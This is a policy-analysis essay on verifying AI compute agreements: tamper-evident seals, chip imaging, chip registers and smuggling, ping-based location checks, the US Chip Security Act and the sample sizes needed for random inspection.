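- Tamper-respondent hardware reacts to an attack, for example by deleting its keys when somebody opens the enclosure.

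Random inspection needs only tamper evidence. The oldest way to provide it is a seal, such as a wire loop or an adhesive strip, that nobody should be able to open and reclose without leaving a mark. A simple seal raises no alarm, so somebody has to come and look at it.

Nuclear inspectors have relied on seals for decades, but seals have done badly in laboratory tests. *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* describes how researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, examined 79 designs, several of them in use or under consideration for nuclear security. They learned to spoof every one with quick, low-tech methods. Johnston and Garcia reported the same result for 94 seals, including electronic ones, in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*. By the time of *ShmooCon talk 2010*, researchers had studied 244 seals in detail,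 19% of which played a role in nuclear safeguards.

These figures mean that specialists who could study a design found a way to defeat it. They are not failure rates from real inspections, which are probably impossible to measure because successful cheating goes undetected. But a state that wanted to alter its AI chips would also have specialists, and could buy the same seals to practise on.

The study of 79 seal designs found that cost was not a good predictor of security, although the most expensive seals in the 2010 talk cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest. The study also found that minor, inexpensive changes could make many of the seals much better. In *Nuclear Safeguards and Security*, Johnston, Warner and colleagues recommended adversarial assessments, in which people look for weaknesses by trying to defeat the safeguards. Seals for AI chips should be assessed this way before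 an agreement depends on a particular one.

A prover that alters more chips has more chances to make a mistake. If it altered 1,300 chips and botched one seal in a hundred, it would leave about 13 bad seals. However, an inspector would see a bad seal only if the random sample included one of those chips.

### Glitter, enclosures and cameras

An ordinary seal is easy to replace because the factory makes thousands that are nearly alike. An inspector can instead spread glue containing glitter across the seam of a server, photograph it and keep the photograph. The flakes settle at random, so a prover who breaks the layer can't easily recreate the pattern. On the next visit, the inspector takes another photograph and compares the two.

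A photographed glitter pattern can also identify a chip. Harack and colleagues think that glitter and photographs might be enough, without a secret key, for a chip register that inspectors update only on occasional visits. Glitter protects only the surface it covers, though, and every legitimate repair that breaks the pattern requires a new photograph.

A physical unclonable function, or PUF, applies the idea to electronics. It is an object whose accidental manufacturing differences determine how it responds to a measurement, so even its maker can't produce an identical one. Tee and Happel's fingerprints come from such differences inside a chip. O'Gara and colleagues describe a more protective version in which the PUF is the enclosure around the hardware:

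1. When the device starts, sensors measure the electrical properties of the enclosure.
2. A circuit turns the measurements into a key, which unlocks encrypted information inside.
3. While the device runs, the sensors keep watching the enclosure. If somebody breaks in, the circuit deletes the key and the unlocked information.
4. If somebody drills into the enclosure while the power is off, the next measurement gives the wrong key and the information stays locked.

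The fourth step is the main advantage, because the protection does not need a battery. A more common kind of PUF, a fingerprint taken from a chip's memory cells, can help identify the chip but does not protect the rest of it from tampering. Harack and colleagues caution that serious questions remain about how secure PUFs are.

Other enclosures rely on continuous monitoring. One design surrounds the hardware with a mesh that detects a break-in. Another broadcasts radio waves inside the box and monitors how they reflect, since a hole would probably change the pattern. Both need power, which is harder to supply if the prover has to ship the server to a neutral site. O'Gara and colleagues suggest backup batteries or a powered shipping service, like the refrigerated transport some goods already need.

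Nobody has tested these methods extensively on AI chips. Most of the research concerns smart cards and small controllers, which use little power, whereas an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and may combine several pieces of silicon in one package. A sensitive enclosure might react to heat or vibration, and if it responds by deleting the keys, an honest prover would lose the use of an expensive chip.

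Cameras are less precise but easier to install. Many attacks on a chip's circuits would require taking the server to a laboratory, so a reliable record that it never left its rack is useful evidence against such attacks. Harack and colleagues propose monitoring the doors and other points that people and equipment must pass through. Cameras can't rule out an attack made on the spot, but inspectors can use the footage to choose which servers to examine more closely.

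### Looking inside the silicon

All these methods compare a chip with its earlier condition, so if the prover has owned a chip for years, the first inspection may come too late to detect tampering. Even a new chip could contain a hardware Trojan, a hidden change made to its circuits during design or manufacture.

In 2025, Harack and colleagues knew of no way to image a leading chip without destroying it. That seems to conflict with *The Naked Chip*, in which Levi and Aeppli (2022) announced that X-rays could nondestructively map all the wiring in even the most advanced processors. Their method directs a very uniform X-ray beam at many overlapping spots on a tilted, rotating chip, and software reconstructs the wiring from the way the X-rays scatter. In one test, they compared the result with a design file in which they had deliberately changed one detail, and the difference was obvious.

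The method is slow. Scanning a patch 40 micrometres wide in enough detail to show features of 19 nanometres took 60 hours. At that rate, one square centimetre would take more than 400 years. Levi and Aeppli hoped that better X-ray sources and optics would eventually increase the usable beam 10,000-fold, which would cut the time to about 16 days. The method also needs a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces exceptionally bright X-rays, and few countries have a suitable one.

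Later work has improved the resolution of the images more than the area they cover. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* describes images with a resolution of 4 nanometres, but the sample was less than 5 micrometres across and the researchers had cut it out of the chip. In *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025) acknowledged that such methods were still too slow for large-scale microchip inspection. They proposed faster scanning that takes advantage of chips' regular layered structure.

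In the experiments published in 2026, researchers still thinned the chips before imaging them. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, used a laboratory-sized machine instead of a synchrotron. It worked 800 times faster than their earlier setup, but they first had to thin an old type of chip to six layers of circuitry. They wrote that the semiconductor industry still had no great option for fast, non-destructive imaging of details below 500 nanometres in its own facilities. In November, *BeST* (2026) reported a synchrotron experiment on one region of a microcontroller that researchers had exposed and thinned.

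Infrared light gives a much quicker but coarser view. Silicon is transparent to it, so a modified digital camera can photograph a chip through its back while the chip is still on its circuit board. The engineer Andrew Huang introduced this method in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023). According to *Andrew "bunnie" Huang's IRIS Robot Peers Behind Silicon Chips*, his automated version photographs a whole chip in minutes if the package leaves the back of the silicon exposed.

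| Method | Sample | Detail visible | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays from a synchrotron, fine scan (Levi and Aeppli) | Patch 40 micrometres wide | 19 nanometres | 60 hours |
| X-rays from a synchrotron, coarse scan (Levi and Aeppli) | Patch 0.3 millimetres wide | 500 nanometres | 30 hours |
| X-rays in a laboratory (Fonseca and colleagues) | About 1,200 cubic micrometres of a thinned chip | 75–80 nanometres | Just over 10 hours |
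| Infrared camera (Huang) | Whole chip | About 1 micrometre | Minutes |

Only the infrared camera would fit into a two-hour inspection. It could reveal a large block of extra circuitry, but a small change would be invisible because an advanced chip can have more than 100 transistors per square micrometre. Huang intends the camera to be used together with tests that the chip runs on itself.

#### Destroying some chips to check the rest

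A verifier that can't image a chip without destroying it could still destroy a few. Technicians would strip each chip layer by layer and photograph every layer with an electron microscope. In *SoK*, Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) reviewed 187 papers on recovering circuits from hardware and found a widening gap between academic research and modern chips. The equipment costs millions of dollars, and in practice these methods are used mostly for national security and supply-chain checks, so governments may be able to do more than the published research suggests.

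Even good photographs may not show whether a chip has been altered. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, 2026) studied microscope images of chips from four generations and found, in each one, circuit elements that do different things but look the same. The problem was worst in the newest generation, which is still much older than today's AI chips. More expensive imaging might distinguish some of these elements, and designers could make a chip easier to inspect by avoiding them.

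*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) describes an approach called cut-and-choose, in which destructive tests on some chips could provide evidence about the rest. The verifier picks chips from a batch at random, destroys them to check their circuits, and accepts the others if it finds nothing wrong. If half the chips in a batch of 1,000 had a Trojan, a sample of ten would almost certainly include one. If only one chip had it, the chance of picking that chip would be 1%, so the verifier can't rule out a few bad chips.

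Harack and colleagues note that how much this matters depends on the attack. A prover that needs to alter hundreds of chips for a secret training run is vulnerable to random checks, but the checks help little if altering one chip is enough, for example to steal data from a whole group of chips that trust one another.

A state would have difficulty getting its own Trojan into AI chips it buys from a rival's company. It has a much better opportunity if its own companies design and make the chips, and an inspector who arrives years later will probably not find the Trojan.

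The fourth premise therefore holds only for some kinds of interference. An inspector with good records from an earlier visit has a reasonable chance of noticing that somebody has since opened a chip, although nobody has tried this on AI hardware and the poor results for seals are a reason for caution. An inspector will probably not find a Trojan inserted at the factory or detect that somebody copied a key without damaging the chip. Whether a violation leaves traces depends almost entirely on logs that chips do not yet keep.

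### What the host has to reveal

Harack and colleagues expect inspectors to learn few secrets in a data centre and point out that nuclear arms inspectors successfully visited much more sensitive places.

That argument is strongest for an inspector who brings no equipment. An inspector who reads logs, photographs glitter or uses an infrared camera carries instruments that could also record other things. Both sides would need to examine them, and the host might reasonably insist that the instruments never leave the site. The log should be fairly harmless, since it contains only hashes.

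Armed forces may need to keep secret that a site exists or how many chips it has, and an inspector who enters learns both. O'Gara and colleagues warn that computing hardware is already a major target for espionage and that information about military AI is especially sensitive. Harack and colleagues add that a state could misuse a challenge inspection by demanding access for reasons unrelated to the agreement. Random selection makes such misuse harder, as long as the verifier cannot influence the result.

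Companies have different worries about inspection. A cloud provider's chips may hold the data of customers who aren't party to the agreement, and removing a server could interrupt their work. AI developers may fear that information shared with a government agency will leak to competitors. O'Gara and colleagues think this fear alone could do harm, because developers who feel less secure may rush to stay ahead.

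Inspection could also expose chipmakers' secrets. Levi and Aeppli claimed that their X-ray method could reveal any Trojan or trade secret in a chip. If the method became fast enough for inspections, a verifier could use it to copy legitimate circuits as well as find malicious ones, so companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would probably object.

To limit what it reveals, the host could have the chip inspected at a neutral site, but inspectors would then be unable to examine the cabling or search the building for hidden equipment. Alternatively, the host could let inspectors into the building but restrict what they see. Nuclear inspectors have sometimes weighed or measured an object without seeing it directly, or looked at it while a shroud covered the sensitive parts. A data centre could similarly cover the racks around the selected server. This would work well for checking one chip, but inspectors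 could miss an undeclared cable behind the cover.

Harack and colleagues also advise states to keep AI infrastructure away from military hardware and other sensitive assets where possible. This is sensible for new commercial data centres, but it doesn't help when the AI chips are themselves military equipment. The owners of those chips would probably allow inspection only at a neutral site.

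## Knowing which chips exist and where they are

Suppose a state registers 100,000 AI chips and keeps another 5,000 in an undeclared building. The verifier could inspect every registered chip, find nothing wrong, and still not know about the other 5,000. If the hidden chips were H100s running at full speed, they could finish a forbidden run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about 23 days. Random inspection therefore depends on the fifth premise, that the verifier knows which chips exist, but can do very little to provide that knowledge.

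### What a chip register has to record

A chip register is a list of AI chips with their identifiers, owners and declared locations. Keeping it accurate is harder than compiling it, because chips change hands. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), the researcher Jacob Feldgoise explains that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that each sale creates an opportunity for smuggling. The register would need an entry for each of these sales and for every later move, repair and disposal.

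The identifier must belong to one chip for life, even if the chip moves to another server. An inspector must be able to read it from the hardware, a distant server must be able to request it from the chip, and the prover must be unable to transfer it to a different chip. A printed number or a secret key alone meets only some of these requirements, so a good register would probably hold both, perhaps with a photographed glitter pattern or an electronic fingerprint as well.

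An inspection that only counts machines is easy to fool. *AI Chip Smuggling*, from the British research institute BISI, warns that smugglers can pass an audit by showing inspectors non-functional replica servers while the real chips are elsewhere. Having each chip sign a fresh message would expose these replicas, as long as nobody had copied the real chips' keys.

A state could also remove working chips from the register by reporting them as broken. AI chips fail often, so a state with 100,000 of them might report 2,000 failures in a year without arousing suspicion. If 1,300 of those chips still worked, they would be enough for a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about 90 days. The verifier could prevent this by requiring the state to hand over dead chips or destroy them while an inspector watches.

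### Listed chips and unlisted chips

To confirm that a listed chip is in place, the verifier needs its serial number and address. Someone can then visit the address, or a server can send the chip a message. If the chip is missing, the verifier knows which chip it is and who its last known owner was.

Proving that there are no unlisted chips is much harder, because the verifier doesn't know what to ask for or where to look. If it searches a hundred buildings and finds none, there could still be some in another building. The prover can't settle the question by opening the warehouses it has declared, because it could also have a secret one.

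The alternative to searching is bookkeeping. Nuclear inspectors do something similar with uranium, comparing the amount that enters a plant with the amount that leaves it or remains there. For the chips in one country, the sum would be

unexplained chips = chips made + imports − exports − chips destroyed − chips registered

Totals alone are too crude to show whether enough chips for the forbidden run are missing. A 1% error in Harack and colleagues' figure of 3.76 million Nvidia chips for 2023 would be 37,600 chips, while the run needs only 1,300, or 0.035% of the total. The records therefore have to track each chip by its identifier, so that any missing chip can be matched to a serial number and a last known owner.

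Tracking individual chips is most practical if it starts at the factory. TSMC makes most advanced chips, so its records and those of its customers would cover most new production. They would not cover chips made in a state's own factories. A treaty that bound China, for instance, would also need a way to count Chinese-made chips, and the verifier would probably want people or equipment inside the plants. Chips sold before the register opened could be added only by using old sales records and an honest first declaration.

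Hidden chips need electricity and cooling, but a stock large enough to be dangerous may not need much of either. Epoch AI's estimate for the Google site in Nebraska is equivalent to about 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The table applies that figure to hidden stocks of different sizes. It assumes the chips run at full speed, which real training runs don't reach, so actual training would take longer than shown.

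| Hidden H100s | Power needed | Time for 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Time for 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 0.15 megawatts | 89 days | 2.4 years |
| 1,300 | 1.5 megawatts | 9 days | 89 days |
| 13,000 | 15 megawatts | 21 hours | 9 days |

Satellites have a good chance of finding a site that draws hundreds of megawatts. But a 1.5-megawatt load could fit in an ordinary industrial building, and a cheat could break the draft superintelligence treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations with a tenth of that power. So the register has to be accurate to within a few hundred chips out of millions, unless the agreement has another way to find hidden chips.

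### How many chips have gone astray

The best evidence on how well governments track AI chips comes from American export controls. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China since 2022. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Together, those chips would have as much computing power as one or two of the largest AI supercomputers had in early 2026. If each were as fast as an H100, 0.3% of them would be enough for the 90-day run.

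The interview attributes the figure only to "one estimate", but it names two organisations that have built statistical models of smuggling: Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Epoch AI is the likelier source, because CNAS's smuggling report (CNAS, 2025) came out in June, too early to cover all of 2025.

Either way, the figure is an extrapolation. Indictments and press investigations have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, and the chips in those schemes set a minimum. The researchers must also estimate how much smuggling remains undiscovered. Feldgoise compares smuggling to an iceberg and says it matters a great deal whether 50% or 90% lies below the waterline. If the known schemes involved 50,000 chips, for example, the total would be 100,000 at 50% and 500,000 at 90%.

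Individual smuggling cases can involve large quantities. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a New York Times report of a market vendor who arranged a shipment worth over $100 million in Shenzhen. It also cites a Bloomberg report of a deal in which more than 8,000 AI chips reached Russia within six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company, about six times as many chips as the 90-day run would need.

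Nvidia now accepts that smuggling happens. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, criticised Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for saying there was no evidence that anyone was getting around the controls. But on 3 December 2026, Huang told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

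These chips pose a different problem from the secret warehouse because the manufacturer has a record of making them. If a company in Malaysia bought a chip and secretly sent it to China, a register would still list the chip at the company's Malaysian address, but a random visit there could reveal that it was missing. Smuggling on this scale is evidence that records of the first sale are a poor guide to where chips are two years later. A register that somebody regularly checks could be much more accurate.

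Under a treaty with China, the verifier could give Beijing the serial numbers of chips that Nvidia had made but nobody had declared. Chinese officials could reply, perhaps truthfully, that private smugglers had brought the chips in and that the state did not know who had them. A missing chip would therefore justify an investigation, but it would not prove that the government had broken the agreement.

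### Measuring distance by delay

The cheapest way to keep checking a listed chip's location is to time its answers. A ping-based location check has four steps:

1. A server at a known place, which the verifier trusts, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the register.
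4. The server converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

No signal travels faster than light, so the distance *d* cannot exceed

*d* ≤ *v* × (*t* − *p*) ÷ 2

Here *t* is the total time, *p* is the least time the chip needs to sign, and *v* is the speed of the signal. The division by two is there because the message travels both ways. Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds and the verifier allows nothing for signing, the chip is within

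200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

Subtracting a signing time of 4 milliseconds would shrink the limit to 600 kilometres. But if the prover found a way to sign in 1 millisecond, the chip could really be 900 kilometres away, so a cautious verifier would set *p* close to zero. The verifier might also assume a higher signal speed, because light and radio waves travel about 300 kilometres per millisecond through air and a state could build a faster radio link. With both assumptions, the same answer only puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres.

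Whether such a bound is useful depends on where the server is. An answer within 10 milliseconds to a server in Singapore rules out the Chinese mainland, which is roughly 2,000 kilometres away. The same answer to a server in Taipei does not, because Shanghai and Shenzhen are both less than 1,000 kilometres from it. Several servers can narrow the area, since the chip must be within the maximum distance from each one. The method is harder to use near a border. A server right beside the chip would need an answer within 1 millisecond to show that the chip is on the right side of a border 100 kilometres away, and ordinary network equipment may use up much of that time.

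A chip's owner can delay its reply to a ping, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot make the signal arrive sooner than light could have carried it. For this reason, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, considers pings much harder to fake than satellite positioning (GPS), though less precise. It found that a software-only version looked feasible in the near future and relatively cheap.

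Even without cheating, a chip can respond slowly because the network is busy or the cable takes a long route. The server can send many messages and use the fastest response. It can also learn how delay relates to distance by exchanging messages with servers at known locations. One such method fits a curve that covers about 95% of the measurements. This gives a smaller circle, but the chip is no longer certain to be inside it, because about one measurement in twenty came from farther away than the curve allows.

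The location check depends on the chip's signature as much as on the timing of its reply. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, companies already time pings to check which country their data are in, and the hard part is knowing whether the answers are genuine. If the prover had copied the chip's key, any computer near the server could answer while the chip was in another country. Forwarding the message to the distant chip would not work, because the detour would take extra time.

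Air-gapped chips cannot respond to pings, and even at an ordinary site the owner has to let pings through its firewall. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* adds that pings reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse and have not yet been switched on. Smugglers have their best opportunities at this stage, because a chip that has never been installed has no record of responses that would stop if it were smuggled.

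Pings also don't reveal who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American company, or could be part of a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. This is a sound objection to treating location as proof of compliance. The article's claim that tracking is infeasible at scale is weaker, because it concerns following chips in real time, which is much harder than checking their rough location once a day.

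The most important limit for the fifth premise is that the server can ping only chips whose keys it knows. Pings can help verify the recorded locations of registered chips, but they cannot reveal chips that were never registered.

### The CSET comparison

Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen made the most thorough comparison of these methods so far in *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They asked how the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, could find out whether chips had left their approved destinations. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the team assessed five categories of method on whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

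| Method | How it works | Met all four criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Somebody visits the chip | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends the chip in for checking | No |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the chip on camera | No |
| Inventory management tools | Software keeps track of the owner's hardware | No |
| Geolocation | The chip's position comes from GPS, from the networks it connects to, or from timed pings | Only pings |

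All the rejected methods fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. According to the second IAPS paper, an owner could stage a video or generate it with AI, even if an auditor was directing the camera.

Shavit's plan lets the prover ship selected chips to a neutral site, so it shares some of the weakness of mail-in inspections. A shipped chip is poor evidence of location, because a smuggler could bring it back from a forbidden country, mail it in, and return it to that country afterwards. Shavit's inspector mainly checks the log and looks for signs of tampering, which can be done at the neutral site. But an inspection there should not count as proof that the chip had been at its declared address.

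The CSET team then compared the two remaining methods, pings and physical inspections. They simulated more than 10 million scenarios and calculated what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it could be expected to find. A diverted chip is one that has gone to a place or a user that the export rules forbid. In every scenario, pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections did.

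Suppose, as an illustration, that a country has exported 100,000 chips and smugglers have diverted 1% of them. Inspectors who check 2,000 chips at random should find about 20 missing. If pings reach every chip and flag all 1,000 that have moved, the inspections must cost no more than a fiftieth as much as the ping system to find as many diverted chips per dollar. Once the software exists, running it on another chip adds little cost, whereas an inspector has to travel to each new site. Inspections cost less per chip at large sites, where one trip can cover thousands of chips, but the CSET result suggests that pings still find more diverted chips per dollar.

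The result held in every scenario, so it probably doesn't depend on one doubtful estimate of wages or smuggling rates. An agency with a limited budget should start with pings if its goal is the one CSET studied, finding chips that have left their approved locations.

### Why cheap pings do not replace visits

The cost model counts only diverted chips. A chip that stays at its declared address but spends the month on a forbidden training run would still answer every ping correctly, so the model would not count it. An inspector might discover the run in the chip's log, or find a bypassed network tap, but the model assigns no value to either finding. Its results therefore can't be used to rank pings and visits as checks on a chip's activity or integrity.

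Visits and pings also support each other, because a visit may reveal tampering that makes a chip's pings worthless. If an agency stopped visits because pings were cheaper, copying keys would become a safer way to cheat, at least for a state with the skills to do it.

Feldgoise of CSET says that pings also have serious limitations and that physical inspections are a useful supplement, especially for following up on suspicious cases. The second IAPS paper suggests much the same arrangement, with pings as the first line of detection and a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong.

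Sending inspectors only where pings raise an alarm would work well against smugglers, but a prover with copied keys would raise no alarms and so receive no visits. Making a small share of the visits random would correct this, because every chip would then have some chance of being inspected.

### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require location checks by law. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, with a companion bill from Senator Tom Cotton. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, lists sponsors from both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

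The first version, the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), demanded a "chip security mechanism" but defined it only as a security mechanism in software, firmware, hardware or physical form. Later drafts are more specific. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered to the annual defence bill in June, names these options among others:

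- periodic audits or inventories at the place where the chips are supposed to be;
- periodic statements by an American company, or another that the Commerce Department considers reliable, that it can account for all the chips and has kept continuous control of them;
- ping-based location checks using a trusted server.

The department would have to publish draft rules within 270 days of the law taking effect and apply final ones within a year. It could require different mechanisms for different regions and companies. Under the June text, companies could choose their own method only if the department let them, although the Heritage Foundation praises the bill for giving them that choice. CSET recommends that the department at first accept any method that meets all four of CSET's criteria, which would allow visits and pings. Company statements are not among the five categories CSET reviewed,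 and they depend heavily on the signer's honesty.

The same text would let the Commerce Department keep a record of exported AI chips, with the location and current user of each, and require anyone in the supply chain to provide the information. This would be a chip register, although the department may keep one and does not have to. The text also sets limits:

- It does not direct the department to require a "kill switch" or any other feature that could hinder a chip's performance.
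- It does not direct the department to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.
- It applies only to chips meant for AI data centres, and to none that are inside the United States.
- The department can waive the requirements if they place an undue burden on American competitiveness.

The bill also does not provide for an inspectorate. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bureau would need ten extra full-time-equivalent staff, at an average of $240,000 a year each, for a total of $12 million up to 2031. They would write rules, process licences, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. Exporters would presumably have to organise and pay for any regular audits themselves.

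#### Objections from the industry

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposes the bill. In March 2026 it called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the association and other industry bodies also signed a letter that called the requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full technical review before Congress legislated.

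Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that the company's representatives had responded to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this". This is only Foster's account, since Newsroom America notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But Nvidia has since made its own monitoring system, Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for some overseas cloud companies, which supports his account. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), given to the Senate Banking Committee, says that the system was meant to help detect and prevent smuggling, and that no company could stop smuggling alone.

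The association's strongest remaining objection is that this approach is untested. Nobody has shown that pings from hundreds of thousands of chips would withstand an opponent with a state's resources, but they don't need to for the bill's purpose, which is to catch commercial smugglers.

Nvidia's other concern is commercial. Transformer describes a fear that overseas customers will lose trust in American chips if they think the chips are tracking them or contain a backdoor, a hidden way in. Supporters at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund reply that companies, not the government, would receive the location data, and would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The June text, however, lets the Commerce Department record where every exported chip is and who uses it. A foreign customer could reasonably object to this even if the chip had no backdoor.

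#### Where the bill stands

Supporters have tried to pass the Act by attaching it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported on the plan to add it with two other bills on exports to China. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) explains that his was the last approval the plan needed, because House and Senate leaders had already agreed.

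The defence bill then appeared with language from the Chip Security Act, Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) reported on 9 December. Congress still had to vote on the bill, and the final wording may differ from the June text.

### A register that two rivals could use

If the Act becomes law, it could produce the first large government register of AI chips that somebody regularly checks, but it would cover only American chips abroad. An agreement between the United States and China would also have to cover the chips in American data centres, which the June text exempts, and the chips that China makes for itself. The June text ties its security requirements to exports and transfers, so a chip already abroad that stays with its owner might never have to meet them, although the department could still put it on the list.

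Each side would probably have to begin by declaring all its AI chips. The other could check the declaration against manufacturers' sales records, customs data and its own intelligence, and ask about any serial number that appeared only in the declaration or only in those sources. The hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips would be the hardest to account for, since their owners have good reason to hide from both governments. New chips would be registered at the factory. After a few years the old, poorly documented chips would matter less, because newer ones would supply most of the computing power.

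The fifth premise is therefore realistic for new chips from the few companies that dominate the market, if those companies cooperate and somebody keeps checking the list. It does not yet hold for chips already made, and for a state with its own chip factories it would require access that no government has agreed to give. Until then, random inspection can test whether a state is telling the truth about its declared chips, but finding undeclared ones will depend mostly on sales records, intelligence and challenge inspections.

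## How many chips a random sample must contain

Once a verifier has a complete register, it can draw chips at random and calculate how likely it is to catch a violation. The sixth premise is that a small sample is enough if the violation is large. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, and 1,300 of them (1.3%) hold evidence of a forbidden run. One random draw misses that evidence 98.7% of the time, and two draws both miss it 0.987 × 0.987 = 97.4% of the time. In general, if a fraction *x* of the chips would incriminate the prover, the chance that *s* draws miss them all is

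(1 − *x*)<sup>*s*</sup>

With 176 draws, the company has a 10% chance of escaping detection. That chance falls to 5% with 229 draws and to 1% with 352. When *x* is small, the verifier needs about 2.3 ÷ *x* draws to catch the prover 90% of the time and 4.6 ÷ *x* to catch it 99% of the time.

The size of the stock matters only because it affects *x*. If a company with a million chips used 13,000 of them, 176 draws would still be enough. If it used only 1,300, *x* would fall to 0.13% and the verifier would need about 1,770 draws.

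### From a training run to a sample size

To use this rule, the verifier has to know what *x* would be for the smallest run it wants to catch. Shavit derives it from the size of the run, the speed of the chips and the frequency of the weight snapshots:

*s* ≥ [ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − (*H* ÷ (*aTC*)) × (1 − e<sup>−*fT*<sub>m</sub></sup>))] × *T*<sub>m</sub> ÷ *T*

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
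| *s* | Chips to inspect in each monitoring period | To be found |
| *p* | Desired chance of catching the run | 0.9 |
| *H* | Size of the run, in operations | 10<sup>26</sup> |
| *a* | Operations one chip performs in a day | 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> (an H100) |
| *T* | Length of the run, in days | 30 |
| *C* | Chips in the stock | 10 million |
| *f* | Average snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| *T*<sub>m</sub> | Length of a monitoring period, in days | 30 |

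The derivation takes five steps:

1. A run of *H* operations in *T* days needs at least *H* ÷ (*aT*) chips. In the example that is about 38,580.
2. Dividing by *C* gives the share of the stock that took part, 0.386%.
3. Some of those chips will not have saved a snapshot. The chance that a chip has saved at least one is 1 − e<sup>−*fT*<sub>m</sub></sup>, or 95%. Multiplying the two gives *x* = 0.367%.
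4. The verifier draws *s* chips in every monitoring period, and the run lasts for *T* ÷ *T*<sub>m</sub> periods. The chance that all these draws miss is therefore (1 − *x*)<sup>*sT*/*T*<sub>m</sub></sup>.
5. The verifier wants this to be at most 1 − *p*. Taking logarithms and solving for *s* gives the formula.

In the example, *s* is about 627 chips a month, or 0.006% of the stock.

Raising the snapshot rate, *f*, tenfold would reduce the sample by only 5%, because nearly every chip in the run has already saved a snapshot, but cutting it tenfold would mean inspecting 3.7 times as many chips. If *f* is zero, as it is for today's chips, *x* is also zero and no sample is large enough.

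### Why the run must be twice the limit

Suppose an agreement limits training runs to 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Only a snapshot taken after a run passes that limit is evidence of a violation. A snapshot taken after 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations is not, because the prover could have stopped there and complied. If a run ended 1% above the limit, it would spend so little time past the limit that hardly any chip would save a snapshot in that period.

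Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2*H*. The first *H* operations are legal, and the formula applies to the second *H*. So *T* is also the length of that second part, and the whole run may take longer than *T*.

To catch a smaller excess, the verifier can put only the excess into the formula. For a run 10% over the limit, the formula then uses 10<sup>25</sup> operations instead of 10<sup>26</sup>, and the monthly sample rises from 627 chips to about 6,280.

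Shavit's remedy is to halve *H*. To be sure of catching runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, an agreement would have to forbid everything above 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which would also stop some runs that nobody objects to. Shavit adds that missing a smaller violation may not matter much, since a model's error falls only logarithmically, at best, as training computation grows. This argument is reasonable if the limit is a rough proxy for danger, as most such limits are.

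The formula also allows the verifier up to *T*<sub>m</sub> days after the run ends to find the evidence. By then the prover has a finished model and, as Shavit notes, can copy its weights undetectably. A verifier that wants to intervene earlier can set its target at a fraction of *H* and sample chips continuously, but it will have to inspect more of them.

### The 2023 estimates

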